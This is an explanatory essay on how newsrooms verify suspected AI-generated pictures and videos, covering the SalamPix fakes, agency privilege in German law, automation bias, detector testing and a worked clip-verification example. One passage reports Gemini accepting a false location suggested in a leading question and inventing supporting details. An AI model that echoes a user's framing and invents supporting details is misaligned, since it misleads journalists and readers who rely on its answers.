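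Such work takes time even when the answer is clear. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that fakes haven't changed how his team investigates possible war crimes, but "it slows us down". Alimardani and Rigot argue that the delay is often enough to serve an accuser's purpose, because many people form their view of an event before the correction arrives.

The commentator Eyal Yakoby was among those who had accused *The New York Times* of spreading propaganda. In April he posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and claimed it showed the killing of protesters in January. The killings were real, but evidence of them was scarce because guards searched people's phones at checkpoints. BBC Verify and Full Fact exposed the image as fake. According to Alimardani and Rigot, this gave the Iranian government a proven fake to cite when it dismissed the genuine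 evidence.

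## How people and news organisations rely on earlier checks

Newsrooms get many of their pictures from agencies, and editors rarely repeat the checks described so far on each one. They assume someone earlier in the chain has already done them. In early 2026, several of Europe's best-known news outlets published AI-made pictures of Iran because of this assumption. Editors who accept a detector's result similarly assume that the software has checked the picture properly.

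### How the SalamPix pictures reached publication

SalamPix, an Iranian photo agency, supplied pictures to Abaca Press, an established French agency. Abaca distributed them to agencies in other countries, including dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago Images in Germany and the national news agency, ANP, in the Netherlands. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* got its pictures from the three German agencies, and the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws got its pictures from ANP. A picture had therefore passed through three agencies by the time an editor chose it.

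The caption on one picture described Iranian security forces firing on protesters in Tehran on 8 January 2026. Another picture, from February, showed smoke behind yellow cars after a supposed missile strike. DW later found that both were AI-generated. DW had published SalamPix pictures itself. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* lists *Die Zeit*, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Stern* among the other outlets affected.

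The Belgian agency Belga gave the first warning, according to Paul Melcher, a consultant who writes about the picture industry for Kaptur. ANP then examined the files' metadata, ran forensic checks and found several signs that pictures weren't authentic. In early March it removed about 1,000 photos from its database and alerted RTL Nieuws, which had used three of them. RTL took down the three photos and told its audience which ones it had removed and why.

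*Der Spiegel* asked Neuramancer, a German forensics company, to examine five suspicious pictures. The company classified three as probably AI-generated: an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier, a portrait of Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba, and an embassy building in Niger. A fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, had traces of the AI image tool Flux 2. Neuramancer found nothing wrong with the fifth, which showed Iranian schoolgirls. Many agencies blocked SalamPix or sent "kill notices", which instruct clients to remove a picture. DW removed all its SalamPix pictures and added a correction to each article.

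ANP removed the 1,000 photos because it suspected that some were fake, and it probably discarded genuine pictures too, so the total is not a count of fakes. Neuramancer analysed five pictures that *Der Spiegel* had picked because they looked suspicious, so its results can't be used to estimate how many of the 1,000 were fake.

An Iranian photographer admitted giving SalamPix unlabelled pictures from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards. This admission explains how the agencies lost track of where the pictures came from, but it doesn't show who made each fake or whether the photographer knew AI was involved.

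Some of the faults were visible to anyone who zoomed in. In the street scene, DW found writing in no known language, bulging walls and vehicles that match no existing model. The gunman's shoes were different sizes, and part of his hand was missing. The fact-checkers also found deformed fingers in an older SalamPix picture, supposedly of a protest in November 2022. But they were looking for faults in pictures they already distrusted, and editors without that suspicion had published pictures from the same supplier.

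### What the agencies had checked

ANP receives around 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies, and DW has averaged 140,000 a day from agencies since the start of 2026. Nobody can investigate each picture at that volume, so, as Melcher explains, agencies vet a supplier once and then treat what it sends as verified.

When each organisation relies on the check before it, a long chain looks safer than it is. If three agencies and a newsroom each independently caught 90% of fakes, one fake in 10,000 would get through. If only the first agency checked and the others trusted it, one in ten would get through, although the published picture would carry the same credits. An editor at *Der Spiegel* who found a SalamPix picture in all three German databases would have had only one source, because all three had got it from Abaca.

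The failure therefore came from trusting others to have checked the pictures. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that an AI detector had approved them before they reached the newsrooms, so the case isn't evidence that detectors miss such fakes. Once somebody had a reason to run forensic checks, these helped to expose the fakes.

Similar accidents are not rare. Melcher cites a 2026 survey of 534 people in the industry, conducted by Lars Bauernschmitt of the Hochschule Hannover. It found that 23.6% of media outlets had published AI-generated content by mistake, up from 18.6% a year earlier. Those figures include content that reached newsrooms by any route, and they don't count outlets that never discovered their mistake.

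### Agency privilege in German law

German law requires the press to check the truth, content and origin of news before publishing it, with the care that the circumstances demand, according to Universität Greifswald's *Medienrecht* (2026), a set of lecture notes on media law. Under "agency privilege" (*Agenturprivileg*), however, a publisher may generally rely on material from a recognised news agency without verifying it again.

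The privilege comes from some fifty years of court decisions, not from a statute. In Melcher's account, the Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that publishers couldn't report fully and promptly if they had to verify every item themselves. The protection ends once a publisher has concrete reasons for doubt, and a publisher that receives a kill notice must remove the picture quickly. German outlets were therefore probably protected when they first used SalamPix pictures, but not if they kept them online after the warnings.

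Agency privilege limits a publisher's liability for a false picture but doesn't make the picture more likely to be true. The law also gives publishers little reason to worry about some kinds of fake, because only a person directly affected can bring a civil claim. An invented explosion on an unnamed street in Tehran may mislead millions of readers without giving any of them grounds to sue. An outlet can't use haste as an excuse if it created the time pressure itself. Universität Greifswald gives the example of an editor who wants to beat the competition.

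Since the affair, some German magazines have reportedly asked agencies to sign letters accepting full liability for any fake that gets through. Such a letter only settles who pays after readers have seen the fake. Melcher objects that the letters would give everyone else in the chain less reason to look closely. The BVPA, the German association of picture agencies, similarly calls for shared responsibility in *Vertrauen in visuelle Informationen sichern* (2026). Agencies have an interest in not carrying the whole cost, and they are also better placed than a magazine to question the photographer.

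The volume of pictures is also a better excuse for an agency than for a publisher. ANP has to choose what to offer clients from 60,000 images a day, while DW needs to examine only the pictures it is about to use.

### When the earlier check is a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it, or to stop looking for problems that the system hasn't reported. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

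An editor would make the first error by clearing the Madrid video because a detector did not flag it, and the second by rejecting Netanyahu's café video because of Hive's score. Having a person review the detector's result corrects these errors only if that person notices them.

### How well people recognise AI-made pictures

People's unaided accuracy depends heavily on which pictures researchers choose. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people classify sets of 20 images as real or AI-generated. The images came from a pool of 120 that he had selected for difficulty, and the fakes were made with Midjourney. Participants were right 54% of the time, and those who tried again improved little.

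A web experiment with portraits gave a much more encouraging result. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), participants judged one face at a time, either a real photograph or an image from ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. Kim and colleagues, who reanalysed what appears to be the same experiment, report that participants correctly identified 85.7% of the real portraits and 84.7% of the AI-made ones. Participants spotted 88.9% of the Imagen faces but only 80.4% of those from ChatGPT. More confident participants tended to be more accurate, but the link was fairly weak, with a correlation of 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match.

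Even 85.7% accuracy would be poor for screening a newsroom's pictures. At that rate, a person checking 140,000 genuine images would wrongly question about 20,000 of them. The work would also take too long. Pavão's participants averaged 7.3 seconds per image, and at that speed, checking DW's daily intake once would take about 35 people an eight-hour shift.

*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) describes a 2025 study of faces made with StyleGAN, an older image generator. Some participants learned which visual flaws to look for, some saw how the generator made faces, and some had both kinds of training. All three groups became more accurate and more confident than untrained people. Such training may not work on newer generators, since the flaws that people learn to spot may be gone.

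These experiments also test a narrower skill than journalists use. Participants usually see a fixed set of pictures and can't call the photographer or search for an earlier copy. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* instead studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people examine suspicious items together. Its conclusion about groups is more hopeful than its conclusion about individuals, though only "for now".

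### Advice that helps and advice that misleads

In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when people can see a detector's answer. In one experiment, each participant watched a video and used a slider to show how confident they were that it was or wasn't a deepfake. They then saw a model's estimate and could move the slider again. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses part of the data, reports that the model was 78% accurate on 54 videos, half of them deepfakes.

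People who saw the model's answer were more accurate overall than either people or the model alone. This was possible because people and the model made different mistakes. But when the model was wrong, seeing its answer often made people less accurate than they had been before, and some people whose first impression was correct switched to a wrong answer.

People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes an experiment in which people were given a model's verdict on whether somebody was lying. One model was right 90% of the time, but people who saw its verdicts were right only 76% of the time. They wrongly rejected confident verdicts that someone had lied. With a less accurate model, people were right 57% of the time, which was not significantly better than the model alone.

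The study was about lying rather than pictures, and people may be especially reluctant to call a stranger a liar based on a machine's assessment. An editor might be similarly reluctant to tell a bereaved witness that a video is fake. That reluctance would protect honest witnesses from false alarms, but it would also let some fakes through.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues helps reconcile the two results. They pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI to begin with, and to worsen them where the AI was better. A reviewer may therefore make a strong detector's results worse by only looking at a portrait again, but can still add a great deal by finding out who took it.

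Few experiments have involved journalists. In *Dungeons & Deepfakes* (2024), Sohrawardi, Wu and colleagues ran role-playing exercises in which 24 American journalists decided what to publish during breaking news. Their tools included an unreliable deepfake detector. The journalists worked diligently to verify the material but sometimes relied too heavily on the detector. The study is too small to show how common this is in newsrooms, but it suggests that professional habits reduce automation bias without removing it.

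In CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025), Emmanuelle Saliba, who helped develop NBC's verification protocol and now works for the detection company GetReal, calls its product one "layer of confirmation". That is a sensible use of a detector, but a reviewer who has already accepted its answer adds hardly any confirmation of their own.

### What affects the reviewer's judgement

Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's score is one way to keep the two opinions separate. In a 2021 experiment on a different task, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for instance by asking for their decision before showing the AI's. People liked these versions less, so a busy newsroom might be tempted to switch the feature off.

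Groh's participants also answered first, and wrong advice still misled them, because they could replace their answer. *Beyond AI advice* makes the case for combining independent judgements instead of having people revise theirs. Suppose a reviewer is right about 70% of files and a detector about 78%, with independent errors. If the reviewer always gives in to the detector, the result is 78%. If both answers stand, they agree on 61% of files, and the shared answer is right 89% of the time. A second reviewer, also right 70% of the time, can settle the other 39% without seeing either answer. Overall accuracy is then

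0.70 × 0.78 + 0.70 × (0.70 × 0.22 + 0.30 × 0.78) = 0.82

The gain is only four percentage points, and it would shrink if the same blur or compression misled everyone. But a recorded disagreement also shows the newsroom which files need more work, and that information is lost when the reviewer adopts the detector's view without saying so.

How often fakes and false alerts occur can also affect whether reviewers catch a fake. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching pictures for a target object missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Someone reviewing mostly genuine agency photos is in the second situation. If three-quarters of a detector's alerts are false, as can happen when fakes are rare, a reviewer may learn to dismiss them. The habit is hard to break before a fake arrives because dismissing an alert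 is usually right.

Time pressure makes it harder to move away from a machine's first suggestion. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues found that giving people more time and an explanation helped when an AI was wrong and had low confidence. This may not help with confident errors like Hive's, and editors may have only minutes during a breaking story.

### Explanations that only persuade

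Vendors often add a heat map or a written reason to help reviewers judge whether to believe the score. But Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the lie-detection experiment, people who were told the model's accuracy and confidence still did not outperform the model.

*AI-Generated Images* (2026) compares the maps from 16 explanation techniques with the areas that people expect to matter. A map that highlights a strange-looking hand will seem convincing because the viewer was already looking there, but the detector may still be wrong.

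A heat map can persuade people even when no detector produced it. On 1 March 2026 the Iranian photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. An X user claiming to be a visual effects artist posted supposed heat maps of the pictures, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, as evidence that they were probably AI-generated. The maps spread quickly, according to *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026). Two specialists who examined the maps found them odd. One, İlke Demir, thought AI had made the maps, and pointed to a legend that read "Low / High / Map".

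The analysis of *The New York Times*'s photograph from Enghelab Square also looked technical, but it used a reposted copy, a screenshot of an Instagram post with the app's buttons still visible. One image offered as proof was a "normal map", which 3D artists use to simulate how light falls on a surface and which can't detect AI. The journalist Craig Silverman calls this sort of display "forensic cosplay".

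Kouchari's pictures had reached foreign newspapers through Abaca, the same French agency that distributed the SalamPix fakes, so no one could tell from the agency's name whether they were real. Kouchari posted his original files beside the edited versions, and the same three people appeared in the same positions in both. Hamid Vakili, another photographer whose work Abaca distributed, had photographed the scene seconds later from a different position. Two photographers with the same distributor are not fully independent witnesses, but an editor could compare their pictures without relying on a heat map.

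## What a newsroom needs before it delegates verification

Many newsrooms that use AI promise that a person will check the result, but that check adds little if the person only looks at the same picture again. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) describes a test in which three reviewers judged each of 16,038 AI-made videos without knowing where it came from. All three judged 1,080 of the videos to be real, and two further reviewers both accepted 633 of those. AI detectors did hardly better than chance at telling these 633 from matching real videos. Before a newsroom hands any task to software, it has to decide what evidence a person will add.

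### Dividing the work

Whether a newsroom should delegate a verification task to AI depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether somebody can check the answer without relying on the tool that gave it.

| Task | Who does it | Harm if the answer is wrong | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding earlier copies | Software alone | Small, because other checks continue | Open the page and look at its date |
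| Sorting the queue | Software alone | A genuine item waits | Look at a sample from the bottom |
| Suggesting a place or date | Software proposes, a verifier confirms | A false caption | Maps, satellite images, weather records |
| Transcribing or translating | Software proposes, a fluent speaker confirms | A false quotation | The original recording |
| Scoring an item for AI | Software prompts more checks | A lost record or a published fake | None for the score itself |
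| Publishing material from a single source | An editor decides | A false report under the newsroom's name | Often none at the time |
| Publicly calling an item fake | An editor decides | An honest witness discredited | The original file, or whoever made the fake |

Software can search for earlier copies of an item without supervision, because a match is easy to confirm and an item with no match still goes on to the next check. It can safely sort items only if it reorders the queue and never deletes anything. Even then, a delay can amount to a rejection, since footage of a fire is of little use to an editor six hours later. Someone should therefore look at a few randomly chosen items from the bottom of the queue on every shift.

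In translation, software can propose a text for a person to check. According to Thomson Reuters' *The tools that keep Reuters journalists and its customers ahead*, more than 100 Reuters translators use CheckMATE, a program that improves machine translations. The company calls the output of such tools a better starting point for journalists, who then edit and verify it and are responsible for the result. Thomson Reuters is praising its own product, but the arrangement is sensible because translators can compare the output with the original text. Without that comparison, fabricated material can be published. Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026) reported that a May 2026 correction in *The New York Times* revealed an AI-fabricated quotation in an article by its Canada bureau chief.

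An editor can check a suggested street against a map, but can't check a detector's score of 0.93 directly. The editor can only look for other evidence about the picture, so the score should be treated as a reason to begin that search and never as grounds for ending it.

The last two decisions stay with an editor because mistakes in them are serious and hard to reverse. If a newsroom has only one video of a killing, it has no second angle that could expose an error. Calling the video fake requires much stronger evidence than spending another hour checking it, because a wrong call does more harm. The publisher also remains responsible whatever the software's result. Steigenberger explains in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that the code enforced by IPSO, a British press regulator, applies to all published content, whatever tools were used to make it.

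### Testing a tool on the newsroom's own files

A vendor's published accuracy is a reason to try a tool, but the newsroom also needs to test it on its own material. The best source is its archive of items that staff have already verified or debunked by other means, such as a witness's original file or an admission from the maker of a fake. The test has to exclude items that the same tool helped to check, because the tool's past mistakes could be counted as correct answers.

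The test should include each file in the forms it might arrive in. In February 2024, WITNESS staff reported in the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* that detectors recognised a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon as AI-made, but one rated it as real after the testers cropped and enlarged part of it. A fake phone message from President Biden was rated 74% likely to be fake as a downloaded file, but "highly likely real" when the testers recorded it from a speaker. Those tools are nearly three years old, but format still affects results. Yu and colleagues found in October 2026 that cropping a social media post down to its picture helped most conventional detectors find AI images but made most general-purpose models worse at it. A newsroom that uses both kinds may need to give them different versions of the same file.

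Fakes should come from as many generators as possible. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025) argues that a fairly small number of samples from many generators is more useful than millions from a few. It presents a test collection of more than 50,000 items from Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS, which plan to keep adding samples from new models. A newsroom could take some of its fakes from this collection, but it still has to supply its own genuine files, in the languages and from the regions it covers.

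A newsroom needs the false-alarm rate and the miss rate reported separately, because a single figure can hide how often a tool flags real images. In *SynCred-Bench* (2026), an open-source detector called AI-vs-Real caught 78.7% of the AI images, slightly more than Hive's 75.2%. But AI-vs-Real also flagged 69.1% of the real images, while Hive flagged 0.9%.

The more files a newsroom tests, the more precisely it can measure a tool's error rate. The rule of three covers only tests without errors. If the tool flags six of 600 genuine files, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.2%. Fakes are harder to collect, and testing 100 of them gives only a rough estimate. If the tool misses 20, its true miss rate is probably between 13% and 29%. These ranges assume separate items, so 300 frames from one video count as one item. A newsroom that wants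 a rate for Arabic audio needs enough Arabic recordings to measure it, however well the tool did in English.

The newsroom should write down the error rates it will accept before anyone sees the results. It can then run the tool on incoming material for a few weeks without showing staff the scores, and compare those scores with the verifiers' conclusions. The newsroom will also learn how often the tool returns no answer.

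The tool needs to be tested again after every update, and the contract should require the vendor to announce updates. Some will probably arrive unannounced, so it helps to run the same 50 files through the tool every week. If a classifier gives an unchanged file a new score, something has changed, although 50 files are too few to measure the new error rate. This works less well with chatbots, whose answers vary even without an update.

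### What WITNESS's TRIED benchmark adds

WITNESS has published a benchmark for AI detectors called TRIED, for "Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection". In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak explain that they developed it from interviews and from cases that WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force handled between March 2023 and April 2025. The force passes suspicious files from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. The benchmark covers six areas: performance on real-world material, clear explanations, access, fairness, upkeep, and fit with other verification methods.

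The cases support the demand for local testing. Experts struggled with a recorded conversation from Sudan because their tool couldn't process the language. Darker skin tones and heavy compression hindered detection in a video of a Ghanaian politician. The detector also wrongly flagged an audio recording of Ghana's president, and the experts reviewing its score caught the error. Some experts declined cases when the quality was too low for a reliable answer, and a newsroom's own verifiers should be free to do the same.

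TRIED covers practical issues that a table of error rates would leave out. A fact-checker told WITNESS that one voice detector was unusable without knowledge of the programming language Python. Others found confidence scores hard to interpret, or had never thought about whether a vendor still maintained its tool. anlen and Wojciak want developers to state when they last updated a detector and to withdraw it once they stop updating it. They also suggest measuring how long a tool takes to give a result, and comparing how well people do with the tool to how well the tool does alone.

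TRIED is a checklist, mainly for developers and policymakers, and the paper gives no maximum false-alarm rate or minimum number of test files. A detector could satisfy most of its questions and still flag too many of a particular newsroom's genuine pictures. A very accurate tool could also do poorly on the checklist because it stores sensitive uploads or costs more than the newsroom can pay. I would not use either the checklist or an accuracy test on the newsroom's own files as a substitute for the other.

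### What newsrooms' published rules require

The large news agencies agree that a person makes the final decision, but they differ on how far AI may go before that. The German agency dpa (2026) is the most explicit. Its June 2026 directive states that AI tools are currently unsuitable for the final verification of facts, though they can make an assessment easier and faster. The Associated Press (AP) earlier told staff to treat AI output as unvetted source material, in Amanda Barrett's *Standards around generative AI*. Its revised July rules allow AI for early research, translation and transcription but not as a replacement for source verification or fact-checking, and a journalist must review all output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). The July rules may already be out of date, because White's *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026) lists another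 AP announcement in October.

Reuters routinely uses detectors but leaves the judgement to its journalists. The Baron's *AI at Reuters* (2023) reported that the framework Reuters announced that year promised "rigorous oversight by newsroom editors", which fits this practice. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, advises that a detector may be good for an initial check but that traditional verification is still necessary.

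The BBC's published position is more general. Its new editorial guidelines, which took effect in September 2025, include more on how programme-makers should use AI, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. A BBC executive quoted by the trade publication IBC said AI doesn't remove the need for human oversight, given the risk of error.

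The rules differ more on disclosure. The BBC's guidance requires any use of AI in creating, presenting or distributing content to be clear to the audience. Reuters promises to tell readers when AI has done something "primarily or solely". Jane Barrett, its head of AI strategy, notes in a Reuters report on AI that she doesn't disclose using Excel for calculations. Neither rule clearly covers a case where an editor consults a detector and then rejects its result.

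Only dpa has detailed rules on suppliers, and the SalamPix affair exposed the lack of them elsewhere. Contracts at dpa forbid regular suppliers to send AI-made news pictures, and dpa and a group of photo agencies keep a joint blacklist of suspicious sources. But dpa checks material from some international agencies only when it sees a reason to, so a fake from a trusted partner could still get through.

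None of these provisions sets a maximum error rate for a tool, which seems to be typical. CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, notes that few newsroom guidelines include clear oversight mechanisms, and that some call for "proper" use without defining it. Three studies it cites, covering 97 policies, found that they rarely give practical guidance on other companies' tools. The policies also focus more on AI that generates content than on AI that analyses it, which is the kind a verification desk mostly uses.

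### The staffing sum

A newsroom that requires a person to review every alert needs enough people to do it. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate, run on the 140,000 images DW receives from agencies each day, would wrongly flag about 1,400 of them if nearly all the images were genuine. At ten minutes each, reviewing those alerts would take about 233 hours, or roughly 29 people working eight-hour shifts. Reuters' entire visual verification team had 15 people in 2024, according to PTS, Taiwan's public broadcaster.

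If a detector screens 140,000 images a day, of which one in 1,000 is fake, and catches 80% of the fakes, it would find 112 fakes a day among roughly 1,500 alerts. Most of the alerts would be false, and reviewers would have to dismiss more than 12 genuine pictures for each fake.

A better detector would help, but the newsroom would struggle to prove that it had one. Cutting the wrong alerts to 14 a day requires a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, and to show that rate, the newsroom would have to test the detector on about 30,000 genuine files without a single false alarm. Checking fewer pictures is much easier. If editors select 500 images a day for possible publication and run the detector only on those, they should expect about five wrong alerts, or less than an hour's work. The other 139,500 remain unchecked, so the archive must not label them as verified.

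### What to record

Each item needs a record that lets a colleague repeat the checks. It should contain

- the original file as received, with its hash, and how and when it arrived
- the name and version of each tool, its settings, the time and the unrounded score
- the exact question put to any chatbot, and the full answer
- the evidence itself, such as saved copies of web pages and the map or satellite image used for a match
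- what remains unknown, and the name of the person who made the decision.

The wording of a question can change a chatbot's answer. In a test that WITNESS staff describe for the Reuters Institute, Gemini correctly identified a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv when they asked neutrally. When they wrote that they had read it was from the Los Angeles fires, its answer repeated the false location and added made-up supporting details. A saved answer therefore shows what the chatbot returned that day, but a colleague may not get the same answer again, while a satellite image can still be rechecked.

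One overall label, such as "verified", is too coarse. Separate grades let an editor see that the place is certain but the date is a guess. The Tow Center's *Amateur Footage*, an older study, reports that AP verified the person who uploaded a clip separately from the events in it, while the verification agency Storyful labelled source, date and location one by one. First Draft's traffic-light guide rates speaking to the person who filmed a video as better evidence of their motive than finding out online that they work nearby.

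The record can endanger a source if it leaks, so names and coordinates should be kept in a separate file that few people can open. Staff should also know which outside tools keep the files they upload. Media Helping Media's *How newsrooms are applying AI rules* warns that journalists without a policy may pass private information to other organisations.

### Stopping publication and correcting mistakes

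Any verifier, however junior, should be able to stop an item from being published. Schellmann and colleagues note that fact-checkers are often entry-level staff or freelancers whom others can easily overrule. Lifting a stop should require a written reason from a named senior editor, preferably not the one who wanted the item. Software may place a temporary hold but not lift one. Each hold needs a deadline for review, or a false alarm could keep genuine footage from being published without anyone deciding to reject it.

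Readers need the evidence behind a verification decision more than the name of the tool used. Trusting News praises a Reuters article about a false image said to show Renee Good moments before her death. The article explained how her position in the car, her expression and the background differed from verified pictures, and said outside experts agreed the image seemed false. If a detector's result influenced the decision, the WITNESS testers advise naming the tool, stating its known limits and explaining how the newsroom interpreted its confidence level.

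If the newsroom has published a fake, it should remove it, tell readers what was wrong, and notify any clients who received it. If it has called a genuine item fake, it should apologize to the witness and publish a correction at least as prominent as the accusation. In both cases, staff can search the records for other items that passed or failed on the same grounds. They then add the item to the test set to check whether the next version of the tool makes the same mistake.

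### The case for delegating more

All this takes time and money, and many newsrooms have little of either. Schellmann and colleagues observe that mostly the largest organisations can afford the specialists and databases that verification requires. A small newsroom may realistically have to choose between an imperfect detector and no check at all. Software also works at night and returns an answer in seconds, which helps when a false video may already be spreading. Human review is also a weak standard, since five people in a row accepted 633 AI-made videos.

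Live video strengthens the argument, because a newsroom has no time to phone a witness before the picture airs. The EBU describes an Nvidia detector for broadcasters and agencies that scores every frame and doesn't need a watermark. It is eventually supposed to handle livestreams, but the EBU got mixed results when it tested the demo version.

These are good reasons to use software much more widely to search, sort and raise alerts, but weaker reasons to let it approve or reject material, since the detectors in the same study also failed on those 633 videos. Volume is mostly a problem at intake, because a newsroom only has to verify what it publishes. A local newspaper that publishes three eyewitness clips a week has three to verify, and its reporters may know the street or be able to walk there. It is also the least able to notice when a tool gets worse. If it lacks the skills to assess a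 suspicious file, it can ask WITNESS's response force for an expert review. If no answer comes in time, it can report what it has confirmed and leave the clip out.

Some items need less care. If readers send in 400 pictures of snow for a gallery, software could reasonably select them without an editor, because an AI-made snow picture does little harm and the newsroom can remove it later. But a person should check any of them that seems to show a collapsed roof.

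### One clip from arrival to correction

Suppose a regional newsroom receives a 20-second video through a messaging app at 18:40 on a November evening. The sender writes that a police van has just driven into protesters at a crossroads near the station.

The newsroom's system saves an untouched copy of the clip, computes its hash and opens a record. It finds no signed record of the clip's origin and no earlier copy online, but neither absence proves much. A detector gives the clip a score of 0.81. In the newsroom's own test on compressed clips, 60% of fakes but only 4% of genuine clips scored above 0.8, so such a score multiplies the odds of a fake by 15. If about 5% of similar clips are fake, the odds rise from 1:19 to 15:19, a probability of 44%, which is far too uncertain to justify rejecting the clip. Because the claim is serious, the system moves the clip to the top of the queue with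 the detector's alert attached.

A verifier calls the sender and, before discussing the picture, asks what was across the road. The sender mentions a pharmacy and a tram stop. She then sends the original file through a secure link, along with a clip she filmed a minute earlier. The detector gives the original only 0.12, which suggests that compression caused the first score, but the verifier doesn't count this as proof.

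Another tool, which hasn't seen the caption, proposes two crossroads. Street-level imagery shows no tram line at one, which rules it out. At the other, the pharmacy sign, tram mast and roofs match. It is dark, so shadows can't help establish the time. The file's metadata gives 18:12, and a departure board in the earlier clip shows a tram that the operator confirms was running late that evening. A reporter then finds a man who filmed from a balcony. He doesn't know the sender, and his video shows the same van and red umbrella from above.

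The newsroom still cannot tell whether the police van hit the protester, because a parked car hides the front of the van when he falls and the balcony video starts two seconds too late. The duty editor approves the clip but rejects the proposed headline, "Police van hits protester". The newsroom instead reports that a police van drove into the crowd and a man fell, and that neither video shows whether the van touched him. It adds a note explaining how it established the place and time, without identifying the woman who filmed the clip.

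If she had not answered and no second video had turned up, the editor would have had to decide based on a single source, with a 44% chance that the clip was fake. It would then have been right to hold the clip and send a reporter to the crossroads, without calling the clip fake.

The next morning an account on X posts a screenshot of the 0.81 score as proof that the newsroom published an AI video. The editor replies with the two camera angles and explains that the score came from a compressed copy. An hour later the police call to say the van wasn't theirs. It belonged to the railway's security company, whose vans have similar blue stripes. The record shows that the verifier had confirmed the place, the time and the sender, but everyone had taken the word "police" from the sender's first message. The newsroom corrects the headline and the text, states at the top what it got wrong, and sends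 the correction to the two broadcasters that used the clip.
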